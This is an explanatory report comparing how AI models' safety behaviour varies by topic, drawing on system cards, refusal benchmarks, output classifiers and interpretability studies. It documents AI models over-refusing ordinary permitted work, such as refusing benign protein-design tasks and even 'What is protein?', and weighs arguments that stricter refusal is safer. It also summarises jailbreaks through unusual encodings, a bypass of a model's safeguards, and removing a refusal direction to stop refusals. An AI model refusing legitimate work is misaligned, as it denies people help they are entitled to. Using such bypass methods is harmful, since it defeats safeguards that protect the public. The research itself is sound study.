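Grader error is a bigger worry at these levels. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe turn in 2,000, the measured rate would be 0.05% even for a model that never broke the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors. Such an error would affect the old and new models about equally, so the forecast change in a topic is more reliable than its level. The changes are still somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI counted a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing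 many categories. Only the changes for sexual content and mental health met this standard.

Replaying one response also can't show how a model behaves as people react to what it writes. A model that gives in a little early in a conversation may give in more later. OpenAI tests this separately, with simulated users who keep pressing over many turns. In August, Sol did significantly worse than the June model on self-harm in these conversations, with violations in 9.9% of its messages compared with 3.3%. But when OpenAI tried Sol on real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. The company said it would keep monitoring to find out why the results differed.

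### GPT-6

OpenAI released its next generation of models in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the largest model, GPT-6 Astra, matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on all the hard-prompt tests and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. Gore was the only topic where Astra still had much room to improve.

The smaller GPT-6 models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed only about as well as the GPT-5.6 models they replaced. GPT-6 Sol did worse again on extremism and GPT-6 Luna on sexual content involving minors, though neither change was statistically significant. Models trained with the same kinds of data and methods and released within three weeks of each other had different weak topics.

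Eating disorders are another topic that improved late. On OpenAI's August test for under-18s, they were the worst of six topics for every model. The violation rate was 36.5% for the June version of GPT-5.5 and 19.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called these differences statistically insignificant, which suggests the test was small, since a change that large would normally be significant with more than about 50 independent prompts. Astra then made some of its largest gains on the same topic. OpenAI again chose the prompts for their difficulty, so these rates don't measure how often ChatGPT mishandles teenagers' questions about food in ordinary use.

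### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers a broader set of topics, with single-message requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmless rate is the share of responses that did not facilitate the requested harm, and the table below converts it to a violation rate. The first three columns show each model on the API, the interface that developers build on, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives a model). The last column shows Fable 5.1 with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app.

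| Policy area | Opus 5, API | Fable 5, API | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5.1, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 areas | 3.66% | 3.06% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Child safety | 0% | 0% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.72% | 0.66% | 0.70% | 0% |
| Disordered eating | 3.11% | 2.12% | 4.31% | 0.57% |
| Election integrity (300 separate prompts) | 0% | 0% | 0.33% | 0% |

Fable 5.1's overall rate on the API is 5.33%, but its rates for all four topics in the table are lower. An average can't be higher than all the rates that go into it, so at least one topic outside the table must have a rate above 5.33%, and the table doesn't include the worst topic's rate.

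Fable 5.1's overall rate of harmful answers was 1.67 percentage points higher than that of Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release. Anthropic attributes most of the increase to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 areas count equally, a change in one area moves the average by only a sixteenth as much, so the rate for illegal substances must have risen by more than 13 points. The overall score still fell only from about 96% to 95%.

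When Fable 5.1 failed, it usually refused the explicit request, then gave related practical details. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to make injecting safer. Many of these responses discouraged drug use, but Anthropic still marked them as violations because it grades this test conservatively to catch more kinds of failure.

Part of the gap between illegal substances and other topics therefore comes from what Anthropic counts as harmful. Many drug charities give out this sort of information because they believe it saves lives, and a judge who shared their view would pass many of the responses that Anthropic failed. Requests about drugs are also harder to handle than many others, because the same facts can protect one user and harm another. Neither point explains why Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5. Anthropic tested both models in the same way, so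 that part of the difference has to come from the models themselves.

Disordered eating poses a similar problem. Anthropic's reviewers found that when users described restricting their food, Fable 5.1 still tended to calculate calorie figures, most often to persuade them to eat more. Even a well-meant figure can become a target for someone who is ill. The topic has the highest violation rate of the four that Anthropic reports separately, and it was also the weakest on OpenAI's test for teenagers. Because the two companies used different training data, prompts and graders, the difficulty of the requests is a more likely explanation than a shortage of training examples at one company.

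Anthropic had noted that Opus 5 gave longer and more detailed responses than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, and it says it has seen this pattern in past releases.

### What a system prompt changes

The last two columns of the table show results for Fable 5.1 on the API and on claude.ai. The weights are the same in both, and neither test included Anthropic's additional safeguards. Adding the app's system prompt cut the overall violation rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, or by about 90%, while over-refusal rose only slightly, from 0% to 0.34%.

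This helps narrow down why the model does worse on some topics. If Fable 5.1 had never learned to recognize harmful requests about drugs or eating disorders, a page of instructions would be unlikely to help this much. It seems more likely that the model can recognize risky requests but, without instructions, draws the line somewhere other than where Anthropic wants it. More training examples or a clearer policy could move that line.

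The system prompt also changes which of Anthropic's models looks safest. Fable 5.1 had a higher violation rate than Opus 5 on the API but a lower one on claude.ai (0.47% against 1.46%). The API ranking applies to products developers build on the API unless they write their own safety instructions, which Anthropic encourages, especially for users who may be in distress.

Over-refusal barely varies between topics in these tests. On the API, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests about child safety, self-harm, disordered eating or elections. On claude.ai, the highest of the four rates was 0.45%, for self-harm. The kind of over-refusal that Llama-2 showed has almost disappeared on Anthropic's prompts, though harder harmless prompts might still produce some.

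### Single messages and long conversations

A model can handle a topic well in single messages but poorly over a whole conversation. Anthropic also has a Claude model play a user who follows an expert's script and gradually steers the conversation toward something harmful. These conversations resemble how some real ones develop, though they are not plain requests. On the API, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of those about suicide and self-harm (±14 points), even though its violation rate on single messages was only 0.70%. For child safety, the figure was 84%. The claude.ai system prompt raised the results to 94% for suicide and self-harm and 100% for child safety.

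The figures show that a violation rate close to zero on single messages is weak evidence of good behavior over twenty messages. Reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The figures don't show that the model is worse on self-harm than on child safety, because Anthropic uses a different grading rubric for each area and advises against comparing scores between them.

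Anthropic's models, too, have different weak topics from one release to the next. When it released Fable 5 in June, Anthropic (2026) reported some regressions on suicide and self-harm and said it was working to fix them in training. Fable 5.1 did slightly better on self-harm, within the margin of error, and much of its decline was on requests about drugs. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which it describes as an upgrade to the same line of models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

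Results can also depend on what the model is doing. Anthropic tested its models on 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, and on 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. The model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of the Claude Code requests and 85.7% of the computer tasks, while Opus 5 refused 83.6% and 93.8%. A developer who chose between them using only one of these tests would have picked the model that refused less often on the other. The tests cover different harms, so the tools may not be the only reason the results differ.

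### Independent tests

Outside researchers can run the same test on many companies' models, which system cards don't do. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 20 commercial models in ten domains using Aymara, a platform that turns a written safety policy into test prompts and has an AI rater score the responses. The average score ranged from 86.2% safe for the best model to 52.4% for the worst. The differences between domains were even larger. Averaged over all the models, 95.7% of responses were safe on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation.

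A 71-point gap is far too large to be noise. Models from many companies did badly in the same domain, privacy and impersonation. The more likely explanation is that Aymara's policy was stricter than the companies' own, since it is unlikely that every company separately forgot to collect examples about impersonation. Most developers let their models imitate a public figure in a joke or a parody, for example, which a broad rule against impersonation would count as a failure. The prompts may also have been harder in that domain, since nobody matched them for difficulty across domains. The study is good evidence that models depart from Aymara's policy unevenly, but weaker evidence that safety training failed on privacy. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

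Two older benchmarks, AIR-Bench 2024 and SORRY-Bench (also from 2024), found that models refused requests involving hate or crime far more often than requests for advice that would normally come from a qualified professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. This gap has shaped much of the discussion since. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts in 314 narrow risk categories taken from government regulations and company policies.

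Both benchmarks have too few prompts per category to conclude much about any single category. The broad pattern is more reliable because it combines many categories and appears in both benchmarks, which use different prompts and judges.

### The case of professional advice

A looser policy explains more of the failures on advice than on any other topic. The older benchmarks generally treated a substantive answer to a request for medical or financial advice as a failure, so a model that perfectly follows OpenAI's more permissive policy on advice will do badly on such a test.

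None of the eight topics in OpenAI's August table is medical, legal or financial advice. For these subjects, OpenAI now largely tests whether the model's answers are right rather than whether it should answer. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0 out of 100, up from 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. On a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors.

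That is probably better for most users, but it makes the topic gap hard to measure. A wrong answer about a heart drug can do more damage than a gory short story, but the story counts toward a violation rate and the wrong answer toward an error rate. The two rates have different denominators and different graders, so they can't be compared directly. Model M from the first section, which confidently gives bad advice about medicines and retirement funds, could have a very low violation rate in all eight of OpenAI's categories. Its failures would appear in the health and accuracy results if those tests happened to include questions that exposed them.

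Accurate advice can also be unsafe. For example, a factually correct answer can be too definite for someone whose symptoms need an examination.

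## Deliberately stricter rules for biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately make their products stricter in biology and cybersecurity, and both say so publicly. This strictness reflects their views of where the worst harm could come from. Other gaps were probably unintended, such as OpenAI's models doing badly on gore and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 doing worse than Opus 5 on illegal drugs. Those gaps suggest that training worked less well on some topics than on others.

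### Filters outside the model

An AI company can make a product stricter on one subject without retraining the model by adding a classifier, a smaller model that checks requests and responses and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to trusted partners and with fewer safeguards. When a classifier flags a message to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, a weaker Claude model answers instead. On the API, the user gets no answer unless the developer has set up this fallback.

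Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but produces more false alarms. Because dangerous requests are rare, false alarms can make up nearly all the blocks. Suppose 100 of a million biology questions are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would block 95 dangerous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones.

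At launch in June 2026, Fable 5's safeguards blocked nearly all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Early data reported by SecurityWeek showed no fallback in at least 95% of sessions, but that average is a poor measure of how often biologists encountered one. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when the weaker model could answer in its place and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

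In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, so by its revised standard most of the earlier fallbacks were false alarms. Requests about virology, toxicology and drug design still often trigger fallbacks. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises against using any Fable model for professional biology research.

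The cybersecurity classifiers follow more detailed rules. Anthropic wants them to block ransomware and other clearly criminal work, as well as penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. They also block much lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, but Anthropic wants them to allow debugging and routine defense. They don't cover fraud that involves no hacking.

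The strictness depends on the model as well as the subject. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has fallbacks for cybersecurity but not for biology, because Anthropic considers the model less dangerous in biology.

OpenAI has a similar system for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model assesses whether the response is too risky to show. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, another set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through. OpenAI uses the system to restrict some dual-use help that the model's own training would allow.

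In tests without the filters, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 1.1% of harmless requests about advanced biology, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5 and 30.4% for GPT-5.4. Its violation rate on the most severe biology prompts was 5.7%, slightly higher than GPT-5.5's 4.2%. In a separate test, the filters caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. If the model and the filters failed independently, about 0.3% of severe biology prompts would get past both (5.7% × 5.2%). The real figure is probably higher, because prompts that the model misjudges may also be hard for the filters to catch. OpenAI trains the two separately to reduce this overlap.

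### The same biology questions put to 19 models

Outside researchers usually test the whole product, filters included. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 protein-design tasks and made three versions of each:

- The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein.
- The borderline version concerns a protein from a pathogen that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on a World Health Organization priority list.
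- The dual-use version concerns a toxin, or a protein from a pathogen under the strictest controls.

The task itself stays the same, so a difference in refusals between versions should come from the choice of protein. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues put all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, with the same short system prompt. Three judge models classified the responses. A strict refusal is one that declines the task or deflects to a different one. Here are the rates for eight of the models:

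| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
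| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The developer's home country didn't predict refusal. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 are both Chinese but are near opposite ends of the range, and a comparison of American and Asian models on the benign prompts found no significant difference (p = 0.393). This is weak evidence that country doesn't matter, since the panel had only six Asian models and one European one.

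Weidener and colleagues found that the company that made a model predicted whether it would refuse. Anthropic's four models refused about 79% of the time, and the other models about 18%. After adjusting for task and risk level, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 77.6 that allows for the small number of models.

Weidener and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's access path, meaning everything between the user and the answer, rather than to the model's weights specifically. Of Anthropic's 2,223 strict refusals, 99.8% gave safety policy as the reason, which looks more like a few fixed templates than case-by-case reasoning. In a separate set of 15 plainly dangerous requests, every Anthropic refusal was marked as filtered content. The researchers also tried four other system prompts on two of the Claude models, and both still refused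 every borderline and dual-use request in that test. A trained model's behavior often changes with its instructions, as Fable 5.1's did when Anthropic added the claude.ai system prompt. Settling whether the refusals come from the filters or the weights would require running the same weights with the filters off.

RefusalBench is therefore good evidence of what a biologist got from each product in May 2026, but weak evidence of whether safety training carried over evenly between subjects. Refusal rates also varied widely within biology. On benign prompts, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Anthropic may want more caution about design than about prediction, but it is unlikely to have wanted to block most enzyme work on harmless human proteins.

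### Why a high refusal rate can mean poor judgement

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model, but it refused harmless requests almost as often as dangerous ones. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, measures how well a model separates the two:

J = refusal rate on dangerous requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

A model that refuses every dangerous request and no harmless one scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. With the dual-use prompts as the dangerous group, the scores for Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 are:

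Kimi K2.6: 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038

Grok 4.20: 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787

Grok has the highest J of the 19 models but ranks seventh by overall refusal rate. J fell from 0.667 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.234 for Opus 4.7, because refusals of benign requests more than doubled while refusals of dual-use requests were already at 100%. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression. Their test can't rule out that the stricter setting helped against disguised requests, which are one of Anthropic's reasons for having a safety margin. On Applied Scientific Intelligence's updated *RefusalBench* leaderboard, Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign prompts, though two of the three judges had changed by then.

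J depends heavily on which requests count as dangerous. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research; for example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. If the 15 plainly dangerous requests replace the dual-use prompts as the dangerous group, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922, because it refused 96% of the plainly dangerous requests but only 17% of the dual-use ones. Whether Gemini looks careless or well judged depends on whether it should help with research on dangerous pathogens.

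Gemini also partly complied with 64% of the dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues haven't yet assessed how useful those answers would be to someone planning harm.

Models can avoid high over-refusal rates in biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) uses a narrower definition of danger. Its benchmark has 249 prompts on topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, 149 on dual-use work that a developer could allow for verified scientists, and 144 that a model should always answer. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model responded appropriately to 97.2% of those 144 harmless prompts, and the other models in the comparison to between 97.7% and 100%. These prompts include general questions about sensitive subjects, whereas RefusalBench's prompts request protein-design work, so good results on BioTIER don't show that models have stopped over-refusing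 the requests in RefusalBench.

### The argument for uneven protection

The case for stricter rules in biology and cybersecurity has four premises:

1. The expected harm from a topic is the number of harmful requests, times the violation rate, times the average harm from one violation (its severity).
2. Severity differs enormously between topics. An answer that helps someone start an epidemic could contribute to many deaths, while a gory story may only upset its reader.
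3. Harmful and legitimate requests in these fields often look alike, so a developer can reduce violations only by refusing more legitimate users.
4. Users will accept only so many needless refusals, so a developer should spend them where they prevent the most harm.

If all four are true, a developer who wants to minimize total harm shouldn't aim for the same violation rate on every topic. Here is an invented example with equal rates:

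| Topic | Harmful requests | Violation rate | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100,000 | 10% | 1 | 10,000 |
| Biological weapons | 100 | 10% | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The violation rates for biological weapons and fraud are equal, but biological weapons account for ten times as much expected harm. Cutting the rate by one percentage point would prevent 10,000 units of harm in biology and 1,000 in fraud. The developer should start with biology unless the cut takes at least ten times as much effort there.

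The same reasoning can justify a model with a low J, because J gives equal weight to refusal errors on dangerous and harmless requests. Suppose 100 of a million protein-design requests are dangerous. A model with Kimi's refusal rates would refuse about 14 more dangerous requests than one with Grok's, but also about 885,000 more harmless ones. That trade is worthwhile only if one dangerous answer does more harm than about 65,000 needless refusals. Many people would accept it if the answer made a mass-casualty attack much more likely, but not if the user could find the answer in a textbook.

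### Objections

Nobody knows the severity figures precisely. If the figure for biological weapons in the example were 100 instead of 10,000, the expected harm would drop to 1,000, and fraud would become the priority. The direct evidence is thin. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in laboratory work relevant to virology. The models seemed to help on some steps, and so many participants failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real effect. Newer models are much more capable. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind BioTIER, tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI and concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.

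Severity also depends on what a person could get elsewhere. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in 2021. A model that could find it before anyone else would have been dangerous, but today every security scanner detects it. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic says many weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier to block the method, even though the classifier causes more false alarms in routine coding. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the classifier added very little safety.

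A second objection is that developers may neglect rare topics. Suppose a topic has 50 harmful requests, a severity of 20 and a violation rate of 60%. Its expected harm is 600, far below either topic in the table, so a developer who looked only at totals would ignore it. But most people who made a harmful request on that topic would still get a harmful answer. A developer can also underestimate a topic's volume because its users are new or because no category exists to count them. Worst-group training would prioritize the topic in this example because of its high violation rate, unless the developer also weighted topics by severity.

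The stricter rules mostly hinder researchers in biology and cybersecurity, few of whom pose any danger. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty, noting that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, the bioengineer Patrick Boyle describes his daily experience with frontier AI as "one of frustration". He helped to write a benchmark of 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard, presented in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026).

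Both companies now offer looser rules to verified researchers, but OpenAI's biology program is for vetted organizations, so it may leave out students and independent scientists.

### Which gaps would be justified

Someone who favors uneven protection would accept a lower violation rate and a higher over-refusal rate in biology if credible estimates of volume and severity supported them. They needn't accept a high violation rate on self-harm, because strict rules for biology don't require weak ones elsewhere. They would also have no reason to defend blocking "What is protein?", except as a temporary compromise to release the model sooner.

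A supporter of even protection could allow extra safeguards in biology too, but only after every topic had met a minimum standard. They would ask for evidence that the blocked answers give people dangerous abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, and for a workable way for legitimate researchers to get past the filters. A developer could help both sides judge the filters by publishing the violation and over-refusal rates for each guarded subject with the filters on and off, along with the severity estimates behind its choices.

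## Why refusal might or might not carry over to a new topic

Developers can't write safety examples for every subject users will ask about. On a subject that safety training left out, a model has to rely on what it learned from other subjects. Researchers have two accounts of how well this works. One is that a model's abilities extend to more topics than its refusals do, so on some topics it will be able to answer harmful requests but won't refuse them. The other is that the model has a general sense of harm, so refusals learned on a few topics should carry over to the rest.

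### Abilities that extend further than refusals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, introduced the term mismatched generalization. Their argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining covers a larger and more varied body of text than safety training.
2. A model's abilities, including its ability to follow instructions, extend across that wider range.
3. Its safety behavior need not extend as far.
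4. Some requests will therefore fall where the model can help but hasn't learned to hold back.

The third step is only that safety behavior might not carry over, so the conclusion needs evidence. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests. With plain wording, GPT-4 answered one and Claude v1.3 answered none. When the requests were put into unusual forms that the models could still understand, both models answered many that they had refused before.

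The experiment shows that refusal can fail when a request on the same topic takes a different form, but it doesn't show whether refusal carries over to a new topic when the form stays the same. The 32 requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so safety training had probably covered their topics. The researchers limited a second set of 317 requests to those that both models refused when asked plainly, which excluded any topic where either model would have complied with a plain request.

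An ordinary new topic is closer to the safety training data than a strange input is. A question about a retirement fund uses the same kind of English sentences as the safety examples and differs only in subject. The argument is therefore weaker for topics, but its first two steps still hold. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects, while the open training set STAR-1 has eight categories of harm.

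Wei and colleagues also argue that making models larger won't solve the problem alone. GPT-3.5 couldn't interpret one of the unusual forms, but GPT-4 could, and it answered some of the harmful requests written that way. The equivalent for topics would be a new model that is capable enough in some branch of chemistry to be dangerous before its developer has written any safety examples for that branch.

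Requests in less common languages fall somewhere between strange inputs and new topics. People writing in their own language aren't disguising anything, but safety training may have included little of that language. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the same requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text online, but only 43.9% in the six with the least. The drop was much larger for Qwen2.5-7B (from 85.6% to 28.8%) than for Gemma-2-9B (from 94.5% to 70.3%).

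Here the models' abilities extended further than their refusals, without any trick. But a new language changes every word of a request, whereas a new topic changes only some of them. Refusals may also have dropped either because the models didn't recognize the harm in those languages or because they recognized it and answered anyway. Refusal rates can't show which happened, so Aziz and colleagues looked inside the models.

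### How to find a direction inside a model

As a model processes a request, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with harm:

1. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and record the activations at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the request.
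2. They do the same for a set of harmless requests.
3. They average each set and subtract:

direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

In an invented example with two activations instead of thousands, the harmful average is (5, 4) and the harmless average is (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). To score a request, the researchers multiply its activations by these two numbers and add the results. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4. A new request at (4, 3) scores 5.0, much closer to the harmful average.

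A score shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add the direction to the model's activations or remove it from them, then check whether the model's behavior changes.

Aziz and colleagues computed a direction from the ten common languages. The direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in the rarer languages, but harmful requests scored lower there, often below the range associated with refusal. Adding the direction restored many refusals, though the rarer languages needed more of it. In many of the failures, then, the model had usable information about the harm and still answered. The model answered some harmful requests even with the direction added, so low scores don't explain every failure.

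### From one refusal direction to eleven

If refusal on every topic depends on the same direction in a model's activations, a request on a new topic only has to activate that direction to be refused. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, seemed to find such a direction in each of 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

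However, their harmful instructions covered many topics. Averaging across topics keeps what they have in common and mostly cancels out what is particular to each, so this method was unlikely to find a part of refusal specific to one topic.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concern harm, such as hate speech and crime, and others concern requests that are incomplete or that the model can't carry out. The paper compares the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarities ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, and many pairs were too dissimilar to be the same direction.

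The four harm topics, which come from SORRY-Bench, were closer together. Their similarities ranged from 0.92 between hate speech and crime to 0.73 between professional advice and inappropriate topics. The three lowest similarities all involved advice, the topic on which SORRY-Bench found models refused least. With four topics and one model, this could be a coincidence.

The directions for the four topics are similar partly because Joad and colleagues subtracted the same harmless average from each and took all the harmful requests from one benchmark. The shared average can't fully explain the similarity, because the direction for incomplete requests also uses it and has a similarity of only 0.40 with the crime direction.

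Subject matter alone doesn't explain the differences between the 11 directions. Joad and colleagues had a language model label every prompt by subject, and each kind of refusal covered many subjects, with politics and law appearing in all 11. The evidence that the directions follow the reason for refusing is much weaker. The researchers rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the direction and added it to Gemma. In one case, the number of refusals that cited the model's own limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50, but the other five rewrites changed the count by seven or fewer.

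Adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse nearly everything, harmful or not, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar effect in Gemma-2-9B, which still refused requests to reveal a system prompt but did so in the language it uses to refuse harmful content. Joad and colleagues added the directions at a strength where most of them brought the refusal rate close to 100%, which would hide many differences between them. At lower strengths, the directions for harm raised refusal faster than the others did.

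Removing directions showed more of a difference. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one kind of refusal undid at most 14% of refusals across a mixed set of prompts, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of kinds undid up to 81%. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core plus parts specific to each kind. If so, learning to refuse requests about crime should help a model refuse hate speech, but there is less reason to expect it to help with refusing requests for financial advice.

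### Harm signals specific to one category

A direction for refusal isn't necessarily a direction for harm, because a model can refuse for other reasons. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied harm more directly, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 11 categories, they wrote 100 pairs of requests with similar wording, only one of which was harmful. One pair contrasts a fake-invoice scheme with an honest invoicing process. They computed a direction for each category and a general one from pairs across all the categories, and then subtracted:

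category-specific signal = category direction − the part of it that lies along the general direction

In the two-number example, suppose the general direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for fraud is (1, 7). The part of (1, 7) along the general direction is (4, 3), which leaves (−3, 4) as the signal specific to fraud.

Park and colleagues added each category-specific signal to the models' activations on 100 harmless requests and asked the models whether the request could cause harm. The signals for hate and adult content made all three models answer yes much more often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and those for fraud, malware, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no effect. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in every model, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97.

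A model seems to have a specific harm signal for hate as well as the general one, but it seems to rely mostly on the general signal for fraud and financial advice. It would probably do the same for a topic that safety training never covered, so refusal would carry over only if the general signal were strong enough.

The two kinds of signal also interact. The researchers removed the general direction from each category-specific signal, but adding that signal at one layer still usually strengthened the general harm signal at later layers.

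Recognizing harm didn't always lead to refusal. In Qwen, the signal for hate raised the share of requests that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. The signal for illegal activity raised harmful judgments by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%. With about 100 requests, one refusal versus seven is weak evidence of a difference between the two categories, but the gap between recognition and refusal for hate is harder to dismiss.

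Park and colleagues studied three models of similar size and identified refusals by stock phrases. They kept only pairs where the model already refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so their data leaves out the requests on which safety training fails. Those requests matter most for understanding topic gaps.

### Reacting to alarming words

A model that appears to be detecting harm may partly be reacting to vocabulary. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a simple classifier that identifies ten harm categories from a model's activations just before it answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen request from a category scores higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the average was already 0.903 at the earliest layer tested, before the model had done much processing,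 so the classifier is probably getting much of its information from the words themselves.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) found that refusal in eight models depends partly on which words a prompt contains, whether or not those words carry its meaning. Adding one alarming word to a harmless prompt can make a model refuse it.

A model that had learned only to react to such words would still refuse on many new topics, because violence and crime share a lot of vocabulary. It would do worst on harms that people describe calmly. It would behave like the invented model M from the first section, which refuses requests about weapons but confidently tells a patient to stop taking a heart drug.

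### How much of a model's moral knowledge affects refusal

Models already encode a good deal about right and wrong before safety training starts. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced this in OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes versions from throughout training. The activations that distinguish moral from neutral content had almost reached their final pretraining form after the first 1,000 steps. Later training shifted them but left the information intact. The refusal direction, however, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart from before safety training, so safety training created most of it.

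Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. The more moral information he swapped, the more the model's moral judgments changed. Its tendency to refuse changed when he swapped a single harm signal, but swapping more did not change it further. About three-quarters of what drove refusal was unrelated to the moral information he had identified.

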